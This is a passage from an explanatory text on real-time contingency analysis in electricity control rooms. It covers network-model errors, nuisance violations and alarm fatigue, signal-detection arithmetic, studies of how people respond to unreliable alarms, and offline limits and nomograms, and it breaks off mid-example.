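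Most of that criticism concerns models of rapid behaviour, which RTCA doesn't simulate, but that behaviour can still make RTCA's results wrong. FERC notes that some inverter-based plants cut their output or trip when voltage or frequency changes. If a fault removes a line and also makes a nearby solar farm shut down, an analysis that removes only the line leaves out the loss of the solar farm.

Rooftop solar causes a similar error that is harder to see. If customers at a substation use 100 megawatts and their panels supply 40, the transmission operator's meter shows 60, the same as it would on an evening when customers use 60 and the panels supply nothing. If a fault then disconnects the panels, the grid has to deliver 100 megawatts in the first case but still only 60 in the second. Batteries add more uncertainty because they may draw power one hour and supply it the next. As rooftop solar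 and batteries grow, estimates based on a substation's usual share of demand become less dependable.

NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) explains that a large load can disappear during an ordinary fault because some data centres are so sensitive to voltage that they cut their demand, for instance by switching to batteries. It recommends that TOPs and RCs add these reductions to RTCA's contingency list. RTCA would then simulate a line fault near a group of data centres as the loss of both the line and the load expected to drop with it. Otherwise, it might predict a false overload on the circuits supplying the data centres and miss high voltages caused by the lost load.

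NERC also warns that a model may show a facility as designed rather than as built, because developers change equipment during construction and add capacity in stages, sometimes over years. Once running, some sites can change their demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, so a five-minute-old estimate may already be wrong. When NERC published the guideline in April 2026, large loads were not registered under its rules and did not have to set up real-time communication with grid operators. NERC advised companies to share models and protection settings with neighbours when a large load connects near a border.

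Progress has been uneven. ESIG's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), slides from an industry workshop in June, reports that many companies had no process for coordinating the protection requirements of large loads with transmission owners and distributors. Many said they were waiting for or working with another organisation. In May, NERC had issued its most serious level of alert, urging companies to take steps such as collecting specific data and modelling computing equipment separately from motors.

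### Who pays for the detail

Small utilities can fairly object that they can't afford all this. Someone has to update the model after every project, investigate strange readings and keep up with neighbours' changes. A detailed model that is not kept up to date can also do more harm than a simple one, since it may stop the estimator or fill the screen with false violations.

The NERC study group that noted smaller organisations' lack of staff in 2009 also asked why a larger company should have problems caused by a smaller one without the right tools. IID, for example, had about 146,000 of the roughly 2.7 million customers who lost power in 2011, or a little over 5 per cent, but its transformers were an early link in the cascade. Its poor view of neighbouring systems mostly harmed other utilities' customers, so IID's own budget was a bad guide to how much was worth spending on accuracy.

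FERC estimated that its new planning-data standard would add eight hours of work a year for most companies and sixteen for planners, or about $1.7 million across the industry. Those hours cover annual review and record-keeping but not employing a modelling engineer or testing a transformer, so the estimate doesn't settle the argument.

A dispute in the same case shows how hard it can be to decide who should be responsible for a model. Six grid operators, including those of Texas and New England, objected to an exemption for older plants whose manufacturers no longer support the most detailed kind of model. They said the exemption would leave planners to obtain models of equipment that planners neither owned nor understood. NERC answered that without the exemption, owners would have to run costly tests that might endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic models. FERC sided with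 NERC.

The objection is a good argument against modelling everything in detail, but a weak one for exempting small companies, because a company's size is a poor guide to how much its equipment affects others. Influence thresholds would let a small utility focus on the few outside lines that affect it, and let its neighbours focus on the few transformers that affect them. A utility could also have its RC or a contractor run the analysis, since the North American definition of a real-time assessment allows third-party services. But it would still have to report every change to its own grid, and it would lose the independent check that exposed the half-empty contingency list.

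## Nuisance violations and how operators learn to ignore them

A nuisance violation is a reported limit violation, true or false, that gives the operator nothing new or useful to do. An error in the network model can put the same false violation on an operator's screen every five minutes until someone fixes the error. True violations can also be a nuisance if the operator has already dealt with them or can do nothing about them.

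| Kind | Would the breach happen? | Why the operator has nothing to do |
|---|---|---|
| False | No | A rating, the model or the contingency's definition is wrong |
| Already known | Yes | The operator saw it in an earlier run and has begun to respond |
| Covered by a plan | Yes | The agreed response starts only if the contingency happens |
| Outside the operator's authority | Yes | Someone else controls the equipment or sets its limits |
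| Unsolved | Unknown at first | An engineer has traced the failure to a modelling error |

ISO New England (ISO-NE), the reliability coordinator for six north-eastern states, has procedures for some nuisance violations. Under its *CROP.34007 Contingency Analysis* (2024), operators must act in advance on a predicted flow above a line's long-time emergency rating only if they could not clear it within 15 minutes of the contingency. If the overloaded element is a distribution circuit outside the bulk system, the shift supervisor emails the support engineers, and nobody needs to tell the local control centre.

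A violation that is only a nuisance because a plan covers it becomes urgent if the plan depends on a generator that has just broken down, even though the violation may look the same on the screen.

### Where false violations come from

The simplest cause of a nuisance violation is a wrong rating. Suppose real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) predicts 420 megawatts on a line whose owner has raised its rating from 400 to 450. If nobody has updated the database, RTCA reports the line at 105 per cent of its rating instead of 93 per cent.

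Limits can also be inconsistent when nobody has made a mistake. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) explains that companies typically set system operating limits in offline studies, using a simplified model that leaves out individual switches. RTCA uses a more detailed model that includes the switches, so it may compare a flow from one model with a limit from another. This matters most for stability limits, since thermal ratings come from the equipment itself. The state estimator also treats leftover mismatches as small fictitious loads scattered across the grid, which can add up to a significant error.

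Each contingency also has a definition that lists the breakers RTCA opens to simulate it. If the list includes an extra breaker, RTCA may remove a second line and report an overload that would not occur. If the list omits a breaker, RTCA may leave equipment in service that the real fault would disconnect, and miss an overload.

Leaving a remedial action scheme out of the model produces the false violations that western operators complained about to Whitely and colleagues, but adding it doesn't always fix them. Anderson and colleagues point out that many schemes act only when voltage or frequency has been beyond a threshold for a certain time. For example, a scheme might disconnect 150 megawatts of load if the voltage stays below 90 per cent of normal for two seconds. Suppose that after a fault, the voltage drops to 85 per cent for three seconds and then recovers to 93. RTCA calculates only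 the final 93 per cent, so it keeps the load connected in its model and may report an overload that the scheme would have prevented. If the scheme disconnected a generator instead, RTCA could miss an overload caused by losing that generation.

A static calculation also has to assume which automatic equipment has had time to respond. ISO-NE therefore runs two contingency analyses. One allows only the generators' voltage regulators to respond, which represents the grid within seconds of the failure. The other also lets transformers and switched devices such as capacitors adjust, which takes more than a minute. The first may show a low voltage that the second does not, and both can be right. If the early voltage is only slightly low, ISO-NE tells operators to correct it beforehand if they can do so at no cost. They have to act if it is below 90 per cent of nominal.

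### What a static calculation misses

RTCA's simplifications cause missed violations as well as false ones. RTCA assumes that the grid gets safely from its present state to its state after a failure. According to Anderson and colleagues, losing a large generator or an important tie line can cause swings that trip more generators or split the system. So RTCA could find every flow and voltage within limits in a final state that the grid would never reach. It also checks against limits that engineers set beforehand, and can't recalculate them as conditions change.

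RTCA also generally doesn't simulate cascades, because it leaves overloaded lines in service. A line with a predicted loading of 135 per cent might trip and overload two more, while another with the same loading might trip without causing further trouble. The display would show a single violation in each case, and the two would look equally serious.

Transient stability programs simulate the swings themselves and can also solve some contingencies that cause false alarms in RTCA. Control rooms use them much less than RTCA because they are complex, need accurate data on how equipment behaves from moment to moment, and often require very powerful computers.

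RTCA checks only the contingencies on its list. Anderson and colleagues write that, in practice, the list covers equipment rated above 99 kilovolts and generators of at least 50 megawatts. That cut-off would exclude the loss of a line on the Imperial Irrigation District's (IID's) 92-kilovolt network, through which the 2011 cascade spread.

Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European case, apparently the January 2021 grid split that began at Ernestinovo. A busbar coupler opened and divided a substation in two, and the grid separated within 20 seconds. They say engineers neglected this known single contingency because their study model had no switches and so could not represent the coupler opening.

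### When a contingency does not solve

An unsolved contingency, like those ERCOT had in its 2025 ice storm, may mean that the grid would suffer voltage collapse (an uncontrolled fall in voltage) or only that the model contains an error, and it is hard to tell which.

Suppose a town draws 1.2 units of real power, and no reactive power, from a distant source that holds its own voltage at 1. If the lines between them have a combined reactance X, the most power they can deliver is

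P = 1 / (2X)

Two parallel lines supply the town, each with a reactance of 0.25. If one trips, the town's voltage settles at about 95 per cent, and the remaining line can deliver up to 2 units. Beyond that limit, the circuit equations have no solution.

Suppose the model gives the surviving line a reactance of 0.5, a factor-of-two discrepancy like the one at the Coachella Valley transformers. In the model, the line can then deliver at most 1 unit, less than the town needs, so the calculation can't converge. The same model would solve easily with both lines in service, and nothing would look wrong until RTCA simulated the loss. If the line's true reactance were 0.5, the collapse would be real, and the operator would see the same unsolved contingency.

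Operators have a rule of thumb for judging how close the grid is to collapse, which Anderson and colleagues give as 500 megawatts over 500 miles of 500-kilovolt line, or 300 megawatts over 300 miles at 345 kilovolts. The rule may help show whether a collapse is plausible, but it can't replace a voltage stability study. Operators therefore treat an unsolved contingency as a possible collapse and usually call the operations engineer immediately.

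At ISO-NE, an unsolved contingency blinks pink or purple on the RTCA display and sounds an alarm. The operator acknowledges the alarm, then removes the same element in a separate study program. If that doesn't explain why the contingency didn't solve, the operator can run the contingency analysis in study mode and pause it after the element is removed but before any remedial action schemes operate. The operator also compares results with local control centres and, where relevant, neighbouring coordinators. If the contingency solves for them, ISO-NE asks them to keep assessing it at least every 30 minutes. If nobody has found the reason within 15 minutes, the operator calls for technical support.

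Once a shift, the supervisor checks that operators have properly acknowledged every unsolved contingency. This makes it harder to overlook one completely, although an operator can click to acknowledge a contingency without examining it.

### One false result in ten thousand

A control room that tests 9,000 contingencies every five minutes calculates

9,000 × 288 = 2,592,000

cases a day. If only 0.01 per cent of them produced a false violation, the operators would get about 259 false reports a day, or 0.9 per run. RTCA would avoid a false violation in 99.99 per cent of cases, yet there would usually be one on the screen.

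The operators' workload depends on how often the reports repeat. If all 259 were different, checking them at ten minutes each would take 43 hours a day, or nearly two people working around the clock. But model errors tend to persist, and a single faulty contingency definition that produced a false violation in nine runs out of ten would account for all 259 reports. The operator could investigate it once, in ten minutes, and would learn nothing from checking it again.

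The 0.01 per cent rate is only an illustration, because no control room appears to publish how many of its RTCA violations turn out to be false. The nearest public figure is for unsolved contingencies. In 2020, RC West averaged nine per run out of about 8,400, which is roughly 0.11 per cent, or ten times the rate assumed here. At one run every five minutes, that would be about 2,600 unsolved results a day. Operators could hardly phone an engineer about each one, so most were presumably repeats that someone had already looked into.

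False violations are harder to count than unsolved contingencies, because the contingency usually doesn't happen and someone has to study each case to learn whether the prediction was right. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), a guide to complying with its rules, suggests tracking the number of unsolved contingencies, but its measures for RTCA do not include the share of violations that prove false. ISO-NE's operators log the reason for each unsolved contingency and each contingency they switch off, so the company could probably produce a partial count of false violations from those logs.

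### How a familiar row becomes invisible

Suppose RTCA predicts every afternoon that losing line A would put 560 megawatts on line B, which has a limit of 500. The display shows line B at 112 per cent of its limit. The model leaves out a scheme that would take 80 megawatts off line B, so the actual flow would be 480 megawatts, or 96 per cent.

The first time the row appears, the operator studies the case and calls an engineer, who explains the missing scheme. The next day the operator recognises the row and moves on, and after a few weeks barely reads it. This is a reasonable way to save time, since checking the row has never revealed a real problem.

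Then a crew takes the scheme out of service for maintenance. The prediction of 112 per cent is now correct, but the row looks the same as it did the day before. The operator would have to remember why the row had been false and connect that with a maintenance notice to notice the danger.

A true violation could also appear in the row as a small change. If another line went out of service and the prediction rose to 118 per cent, the scheme would bring line B down only to 102. An operator who had seen 112 for months could easily miss the change to 118.

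Alarms don't necessarily help. ISO-NE's alarm sounds when a predicted flow first exceeds 90 per cent of the long-time emergency rating, and again if it exceeds the higher short-time emergency rating. Once the alarm has sounded for either threshold, it stays silent for that threshold until the flow falls back below it, so operators don't hear about the same overload every few minutes. But if line B stayed at 112 per cent, no alarm would sound when the scheme went out of service. The alarm's log entry also names the contingency but not the element that would be overloaded, so an operator reading only the log could mistake a new problem for an old one.

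Neither the full inquiry nor FERC and NERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) attributes IID's inaction to fatigue with its repeated warnings in the summer of 2011, although the case looks like a real example of such fatigue.

Cassiadoro and colleagues provide more direct support, writing that operators may disable a contingency when its RTCA alarm proves false, and may ignore a tool's alarms or turn the tool off if false ones become an annoyance. They base their report on decades of control-room experience and give no counts. Nobody seems to have measured how many false violations it takes before operators in a working control room stop looking, so the best evidence on that comes from laboratory experiments with other kinds of alarm.

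### Filters and the off switch

Control rooms try to filter out nuisance violations before operators get used to ignoring them, but every method can hide a real violation. The most common method is a threshold. ISO-NE's RTCA displays a predicted loading only if it exceeds 90 per cent of the long-time emergency rating. The ten-point margin gives early notice of growing problems and some protection against model error. It would not cover an error as large as the 16 per cent found at Coachella Valley if the model understated the loading. An element that would actually reach 104 per cent would be predicted to reach just under 90, so RTCA would not display it.

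Disabling a contingency is more drastic. If an operator disables the loss of line A because of the false overload on line B, RTCA will also stop checking what that loss would do to every other line. A month later, losing line A might overload line C, and RTCA would not show it. The accidentally disabled contingency lists that NERC described in 2018 had the same effect.

At ISO-NE, operators disable a contingency by right-clicking on it and changing its status. They must log the reason and update a shared list, so other operators should know which contingencies are off. The procedure provides for disabling a contingency that no longer needs monitoring, but does not mention false results as a reason. If a contingency's definition is wrong, the operator tells the shift supervisor, who decides whether it needs changing and notifies a manager. Correcting a definition therefore involves more people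 than disabling the contingency, which could tempt a busy operator to choose the quicker option.

ISO-NE also allows some severe contingencies to stay inactive, such as a stuck breaker or the loss of two circuits on the same towers, unless its documents or an analysis show that they would be harmful. This keeps the active list manageable. But RTCA won't detect that an inactive contingency has become dangerous, so ISO-NE depends on other studies to find out in time.

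Another approach is to have support staff, rather than operators, monitor the quality of the analysis. NERC's guide notes that, because companies may do this, the rules don't require them to show operators how good the analysis is. The guide suggests warnings when a measure of quality is more than two or three standard deviations from normal. But if a run normally has nine unsolved contingencies, another run with nine would raise no warning, even if eight were old modelling errors and the ninth was a new voltage collapse. Comparing the names of the unsolved contingencies from one run to the next would catch it.

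Calling the operations engineer is the best way to separate real violations from nuisance ones, because an engineer can examine the particular case. But there may be no engineer on duty at night, as at the reliability coordinator in 2011, and the advice can go out of date. For example, advice to ignore a violation because the model leaves out a scheme is good only while that scheme is in service.

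A safer filter would hide only the overload on line B after the loss of line A, and only while the scheme was in service and the predicted loading was below 116 per cent, the point at which 80 megawatts of relief would no longer be enough. To build that filter, engineers would need live data on the scheme's status and a reliable figure for its effect, which are most of what they would need to model the scheme properly in RTCA.

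## The cry-wolf effect and the arithmetic of rare events

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf attacks the flock. People respond less to warnings after repeated false ones, and psychologists call this the "cry-wolf effect". *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) is a book about the effect, with chapters on the likelihood of the threat, the spacing of warnings and attempts to restore credibility by explaining the causes of false alarms.

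Explanation seems to help after a single false alarm. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, reports that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond to the next one as readily as before. But when a hazard produces many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting people to act early. In a control room, an explanation can even make things worse, because an operator who knows why a violation is false has a good reason to ignore it the next day.

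### How an accurate tool can be wrong most of the time

In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of warning systems, a warning is a hit if the danger is real and a false alarm if it isn't. Giving no warning is a miss if there is a danger and a correct rejection if there isn't.

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a real danger. A tool catches 99 per cent of the real dangers, but also gives a warning in 5 per cent of the harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, it would produce these results:

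| | Real danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 99 hits | 4,995 false alarms | 5,094 |
| No warning | 1 miss | 94,905 correct rejections | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of warnings that are correct:

PPV = 99 / 5,094 ≈ 1.9 per cent

The tool is right in 95 per cent of all cases, yet 98 of every 100 warnings are false, because harmless cases outnumber real ones by 999 to one. When it gives no warning, it is wrong only about once in 95,000 cases. An operator who knew these figures would have little trust in any single warning but would rely almost completely on a list with no warnings.

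For real-time contingency analysis (RTCA), a case is one contingency in one run, and a real violation is one that would occur if the contingency happened. RTCA's false alarm rate must be far below 5 per cent, because a 5 per cent rate would put 450 false violations on the screen in every run of 9,000 contingencies. But real violations may also be very rare. If one case in 10,000 produced a real violation and another one in 10,000 produced a false one, only half of RTCA's warnings would be correct.

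Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but the tool then misses more real dangers. The theory measures a tool's ability to tell danger from harmless variation with a number called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the tool above, d′ is 2.33 + 1.64, or about 3.97. If engineers raised the threshold until only 0.1 per cent of harmless cases produced a warning, d′ would stay the same. The PPV would rise to 45 per cent, but the hit rate would fall from 99 per cent to about 81 per cent. To improve both, the engineers would need a better tool, which for RTCA mostly means a better network model.

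Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that a low PPV is common even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because the dangers they are meant to detect are so improbable. Air traffic control software, for example, issues a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts at centres handling cruising aircraft were nuisances, as were 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, which is slightly circular, since a real alert that a controller ignored could count as a nuisance.

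Expert review avoids that problem. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), specialists examined all 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. They judged 313 false, a PPV of about 0.6 per cent.

### Answering alarms in proportion

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people respond to alarms when they know that some are false. They interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered nearly all or nearly none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation on this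 work, Bliss (1993) also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

Matching is a natural strategy but a poor one if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75 per cent are true, and that ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who answers a random 75 per cent of them is right in

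0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent

of cases. The minority who went to one extreme were using the better kind of strategy, as long as they chose the right extreme.

Later experiments show a similar pattern. Schuler and Yang (2022), in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, pooled 68 data points on how often people acted on an alarm without checking the evidence behind it. This blind compliance rose by about eight percentage points for every ten-point rise in PPV. Blind reliance, or accepting silence without checking, rose by about nine points for every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were correct. The researchers screened more than 10,000 records, but only eight had suitable data.

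Matching may also be a stage that people pass through. In a related experiment, summarised in the US National Science Foundation's record of the meta-analysis, 41 people used an imperfect aid over four periods. As they gained experience, a significant number settled on either always following it or always disregarding it. A grid operator with years on the job may therefore be closer to one of these extremes than a student is after an hour.

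### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

If operators reason carefully, false alarms should weaken only their compliance with warnings, and misses should weaken only their reliance on silence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people keep the two separate. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge reading left its safe range, and the students had to press a key as soon as they noticed.

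Eight students worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each faulty aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Students' d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
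| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less well and more slowly than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93 per cent of the aid's true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that the slower students were checking the gauge before they answered. Their checking was imperfect, because they also agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms.

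The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Surprisingly, even before any alarm, they followed the target worse than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they were still watching the gauge. False alarms had weakened both reliance and compliance, whereas misses weakened only reliance.

If this carries over to control rooms, a screen full of false overloads could also make operators doubt an empty list of violations, even if RTCA has never missed a real one. The experiment is fairly weak evidence for this. Each group had only eight students, and one student was dropped from the analysis. The false-alarm group also heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, against eight in the miss group, and Dixon and colleagues accept that the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the joystick task. They also suggest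 that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until later, and so come to see an aid with many false alarms as generally bad. This explanation would apply to RTCA, because its false violations stay on the screen and operators can't see the ones it misses.

### Professionals who can see for themselves

The cry-wolf effect is harder to find among people doing their ordinary jobs. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic facilities. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close together.

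Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also found a plausible reason for seeing none. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, because they were watching the same traffic that the software monitored and had already seen the problem. Grid operators can sometimes do this too, like the one who added 70 to 70 on the Seattle–Renton lines. But in a more complex part of the network, or when the grid is in an unusual state, they have no equivalent of the radar screen.

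Airport screeners can also inspect the evidence directly. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied 99 professional screeners who searched X-ray images of bags using a simulated explosives detector. The detector drew a red frame around anything suspicious, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct. The screeners rated their trust in it at only about three out of seven. They still followed correct alarms far more often than wrong ones, and they found 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs, although the detector flagged only 75 per cent.

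So people can make good use of a tool they don't much trust, provided they can examine each case. The study doesn't show whether the screeners would have used the detector less well if it had raised more false alarms, because every group received the same number. Bombs appeared in 12 per cent of the images, far more often than in real luggage. If one bag in 1,000 contained a bomb, the same detector's PPV would be about 1 per cent instead of 60.

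*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos and tried to spot hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and a warning beep helped the drivers find it sooner, even when the beep came slightly late. In the second, half the videos contained no hazard and some beeps were false. The beeps then made no difference to how quickly or accurately drivers detected real hazards, whether 80 or 50 per cent of the beeps were correct.

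Song and Wolfe conclude that the drivers ignored the beeps, but acknowledge that the task may have been too easy for a warning to help, since average accuracy was 93 per cent. Several earlier simulator studies had found that drivers tolerated false alarms, but those studies had eight or fewer per session, while this one had at least 20. If the number of false alarms matters as well as their share, control-room operators are at particular risk of ignoring alarms, because a single modelling error can put the same false violation on the screen 288 times a day.

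### When ignoring a warning makes sense

An operator who ignores warnings that are 98 per cent false seems to be behaving sensibly, but that depends on the stakes. Suppose it costs $20,000 to move enough generation to clear a predicted overload, and doing so averts a loss of $10 million if the overload is real. Acting pays when

PPV × loss averted > cost of acting

so the PPV has to exceed 20,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.2 per cent. At a PPV of 1.9 per cent, acting on a warning saves about $194,000 on average, nearly ten times what it costs. The operator should act even though the warning is almost certainly false.

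People can be good at this reasoning when the stakes are clear. Getty and colleagues set bonuses and penalties for responding quickly to warnings and for doing well at a tracking task. Their participants responded quickly when the PPV was high, mostly slowly when it was low, and with a mix of the two at intermediate values. These strategies were close to optimal for the payments on offer, so a slow response to a doubtful warning doesn't necessarily reflect a bad attitude.

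Operators can also check a warning before acting, an option the formula leaves out. A ten-minute check at $100 an hour costs about $17 and would save $20,000 in 98 cases out of 100. But checks take time when operators have the least of it. Five warnings at once would keep one operator busy for 50 minutes, longer than the 30 allowed for clearing the most serious violations. In the example with 5,094 warnings, staff would spend about eight and a half hours checking for each real violation they found.

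So far the calculation has treated a real violation as a loss that is sure to follow. In RTCA it follows only if the contingency happens, so acting pays when

chance of the contingency × PPV × loss averted > cost of acting

If the line trips once a year on average and the $20,000 covers one hour, the chance that it trips within that hour is about one in 8,760. In a storm, the chance might be one in 100.

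| Chance of the contingency in the hour | Average saving at a PPV of 1.9% | Average saving if the warning is certainly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $194,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,940 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 8,760 | $22 | $1,140 |

On an ordinary day, the operator would now spend $20,000 to save $22, so even a warning that was certainly correct would not be worth acting on. In the storm, a certain warning would justify the expense but a doubtful one would not. A warning with a PPV of 1.9 per cent would justify it only if the chance of the contingency were above 10 per cent.

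The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the overload could start a cascade costing $10 billion, the average saving in the worst case in the table would be about $22,000 instead of $22, and acting would again be worth the cost, but only barely. Nobody can say with much confidence which overloads would spread that far.

The N-1 rule forbids operators to make this discount. It sets the probability of every listed contingency to one in the formula. Probability matters only earlier, when engineers choose which combined outages to list. After that, operators may question whether a predicted violation is correct, but not whether the contingency will happen.

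There are good reasons to take that judgement away from the control room. The chance of losing a line can rise a hundredfold as a storm arrives, and no operator could keep up-to-date odds for thousands of elements. If a company took risks with its own lines and caused a cascade, its neighbours' customers would bear much of the loss. A wrong estimate of a very rare, very large loss could also go uncorrected for decades.

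The rule is expensive, though, and one can object that it treats a line that fails every few weeks the same as one that has never failed. CAISO reduces the problem for ordinary overloads by accepting plans to respond after the contingency, since a plan costs almost nothing on days when the contingency doesn't happen.

### Warnings that nobody gets to test

The driver who hears a false beep soon sees that the road is clear, but when RTCA predicts that losing line A would overload line B, the operator usually never learns whether the prediction was right. Line A nearly always stays in service, which leaves the prediction untested. If the operator moves power off line B and line A then trips, line B stays within its limit, but that doesn't show whether it would have overloaded without the change. The prediction is tested directly only if line A trips while the grid is still in the state that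 RTCA assumed.

If a line trips once a year, about one in 8,760 hour-long warnings would get such a test. An operator who saw one warning an hour throughout a 2,000-hour working year would wait more than four years on average for a result, and one result would hardly distinguish a PPV of 2 per cent from one of 50 per cent. The Imperial Irrigation District was in this position in the summer of 2011, because neither of the transformers named in RTCA's repeated warnings failed until the day of the blackout.

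The main reason for caution in applying the laboratory results to RTCA is that participants got feedback from which they could learn what share of alarms were true. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, and Song and Wolfe told drivers the answer after each video. People need some idea of that share to match their responses to it, and grid operators don't get one from experience.

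Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured how much such feedback matters. Eighty students sorted faulty products from sound ones by the length of bars on a screen, and half of them had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for the unaided students. Students with the aid reached 2.5 if they were told after each decision whether they had been right, and 2.0 if they were not. The score without feedback was not reliably better than that of students working alone.

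Both compliance and reliance were lower without feedback, but the students rated their trust in the aid almost the same. Missing feedback can therefore lead people to underuse a good tool without changing how much they say they trust it. But students with a second aid, which performed worse than they did, followed it too often with or without feedback. All the students had also practised with feedback for 80 trials beforehand, far more than an operator gets with real contingencies.

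These experiments can't show whether missing feedback makes the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker in a control room, because none of them used conditional warnings. An operator who judges RTCA by how often trouble follows a warning would conclude that its warnings are almost never right, and would ignore more of them than their true PPV justifies. An operator who understands that the warnings are conditional might keep whatever opinion they started with.

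In other fields, very early warnings have a milder form of the same problem. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an alert given too early is more likely to become a false alarm because the threat may disappear first. RTCA warns earlier still, before the first failure has happened. A line may be dangerously loaded at four o'clock and safely loaded by six, so the operator sees a correct warning pass with no more effect than a false one.

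Operators do get some indirect feedback, but it mostly reveals false warnings. When they check a violation in a study program or call an engineer, they may discover that a rating is out of date or a scheme is missing, which proves the warning false. If the check finds no error, the violation is still only a prediction. Over the years an operator will see many clear examples of RTCA being wrong and very few of it being right, even if most of its warnings are correct.

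Control rooms could correct part of this imbalance by learning from failures that cause no trouble. RTCA calculates the flows after every contingency on its list, including those that would break no limit, so any line that trips tests a prediction. If each of 9,000 contingencies happened once in five years, a region would have about five such tests a day. Engineers could compare predicted and measured flows and tell operators how closely they matched. That would be good evidence about the model near the lines that trip, but weaker evidence about heavily loaded parts of the grid where nothing has failed yet.

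In a training simulator, the instructor can supply the missing event by tripping line A and letting everyone watch line B. This gives operators useful practice in responding to an overload. But if the simulator runs on the same network model as RTCA, the prediction will come true in the simulator even when the model is wrong, and the operators will learn to trust a result that the real grid might not produce.

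## Falling back on offline studies, nomograms and operating guides

When real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) stops, or an operator doesn't believe its results, the control room still has to decide how much power the lines can safely carry. It can fall back on limits that engineers calculated days or months earlier. Many control rooms also use these limits when the software is working.

### Limits calculated in advance

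An offline study simulates a saved model of the grid instead of its live state. A seasonal study models a demanding day in the coming summer or winter, while a next-day study uses tomorrow's forecast demand, power-plant schedules and planned outages. Engineers turn the results into limits, and an operating guide lists the limits for particular situations and the actions to take when the grid approaches them.

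In 2011 the western American grid had 81 "rated paths", each a single line or a group of parallel lines with one limit on the total flow. Four regional groups of companies studied the paths before each season, starting from shared models of heavy and light demand. Operators could load a path only up to the lower of its long-term and seasonal ratings, according to slides by the consulting firm Quanta published by NASPI (2016).

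The safe flow on one line often depends on the flow on another, so a single number is not enough. A nomogram is a chart or formula that gives the permitted combinations. PowerWorld's *Nomogram Display*, a help page for grid-simulation software, describes it as a region of allowed flow on a pair of interfaces, or groups of lines. CAISO's *Establishing System Operating Limits for the Operations Horizon* (2026) gives the usual linear form:

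C₁ × flow 1 + C₂ × flow 2 < limit

Engineers calculate C₁ and C₂ offline. For overloads, each is a distribution factor, the share of a lost line's flow that another line picks up, like d in the Seattle–Renton example.

### Two lines and a boundary

Suppose lines A and B bring power into a city, and line B has a summer emergency rating of 1,000 megawatts. A seasonal study finds that if line A tripped, B would pick up 60 per cent of its flow. Other lines, mainly line C, would take the rest. The grid is then secure against losing A as long as

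flow on B + 0.6 × flow on A ≤ 1,000

On a chart with A's flow on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the boundary is a straight line that slopes down from 1,000. Operators keep the grid below this line. A complete nomogram would have another boundary for the loss of B.

| | Cool evening | Line C out for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on A (MW) | 800 | 700 |
| Flow on B (MW) | 560 | 500 |
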